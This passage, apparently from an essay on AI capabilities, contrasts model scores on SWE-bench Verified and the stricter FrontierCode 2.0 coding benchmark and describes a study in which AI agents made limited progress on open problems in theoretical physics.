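Programming has both kinds of task. SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, checks only that a fix passes the hidden tests. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a project's maintainers would merge the change, which also depends on whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the gap. Models are improving on FrontierCode too, as Fable 5.2's gain over Fable 5.1 showed, and a gap between the two kinds of task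 can grow even while models get better at both.

Ansari and colleagues found the same limit in physics. After finding that models could solve most well-posed questions, they gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than such agents had made in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems.
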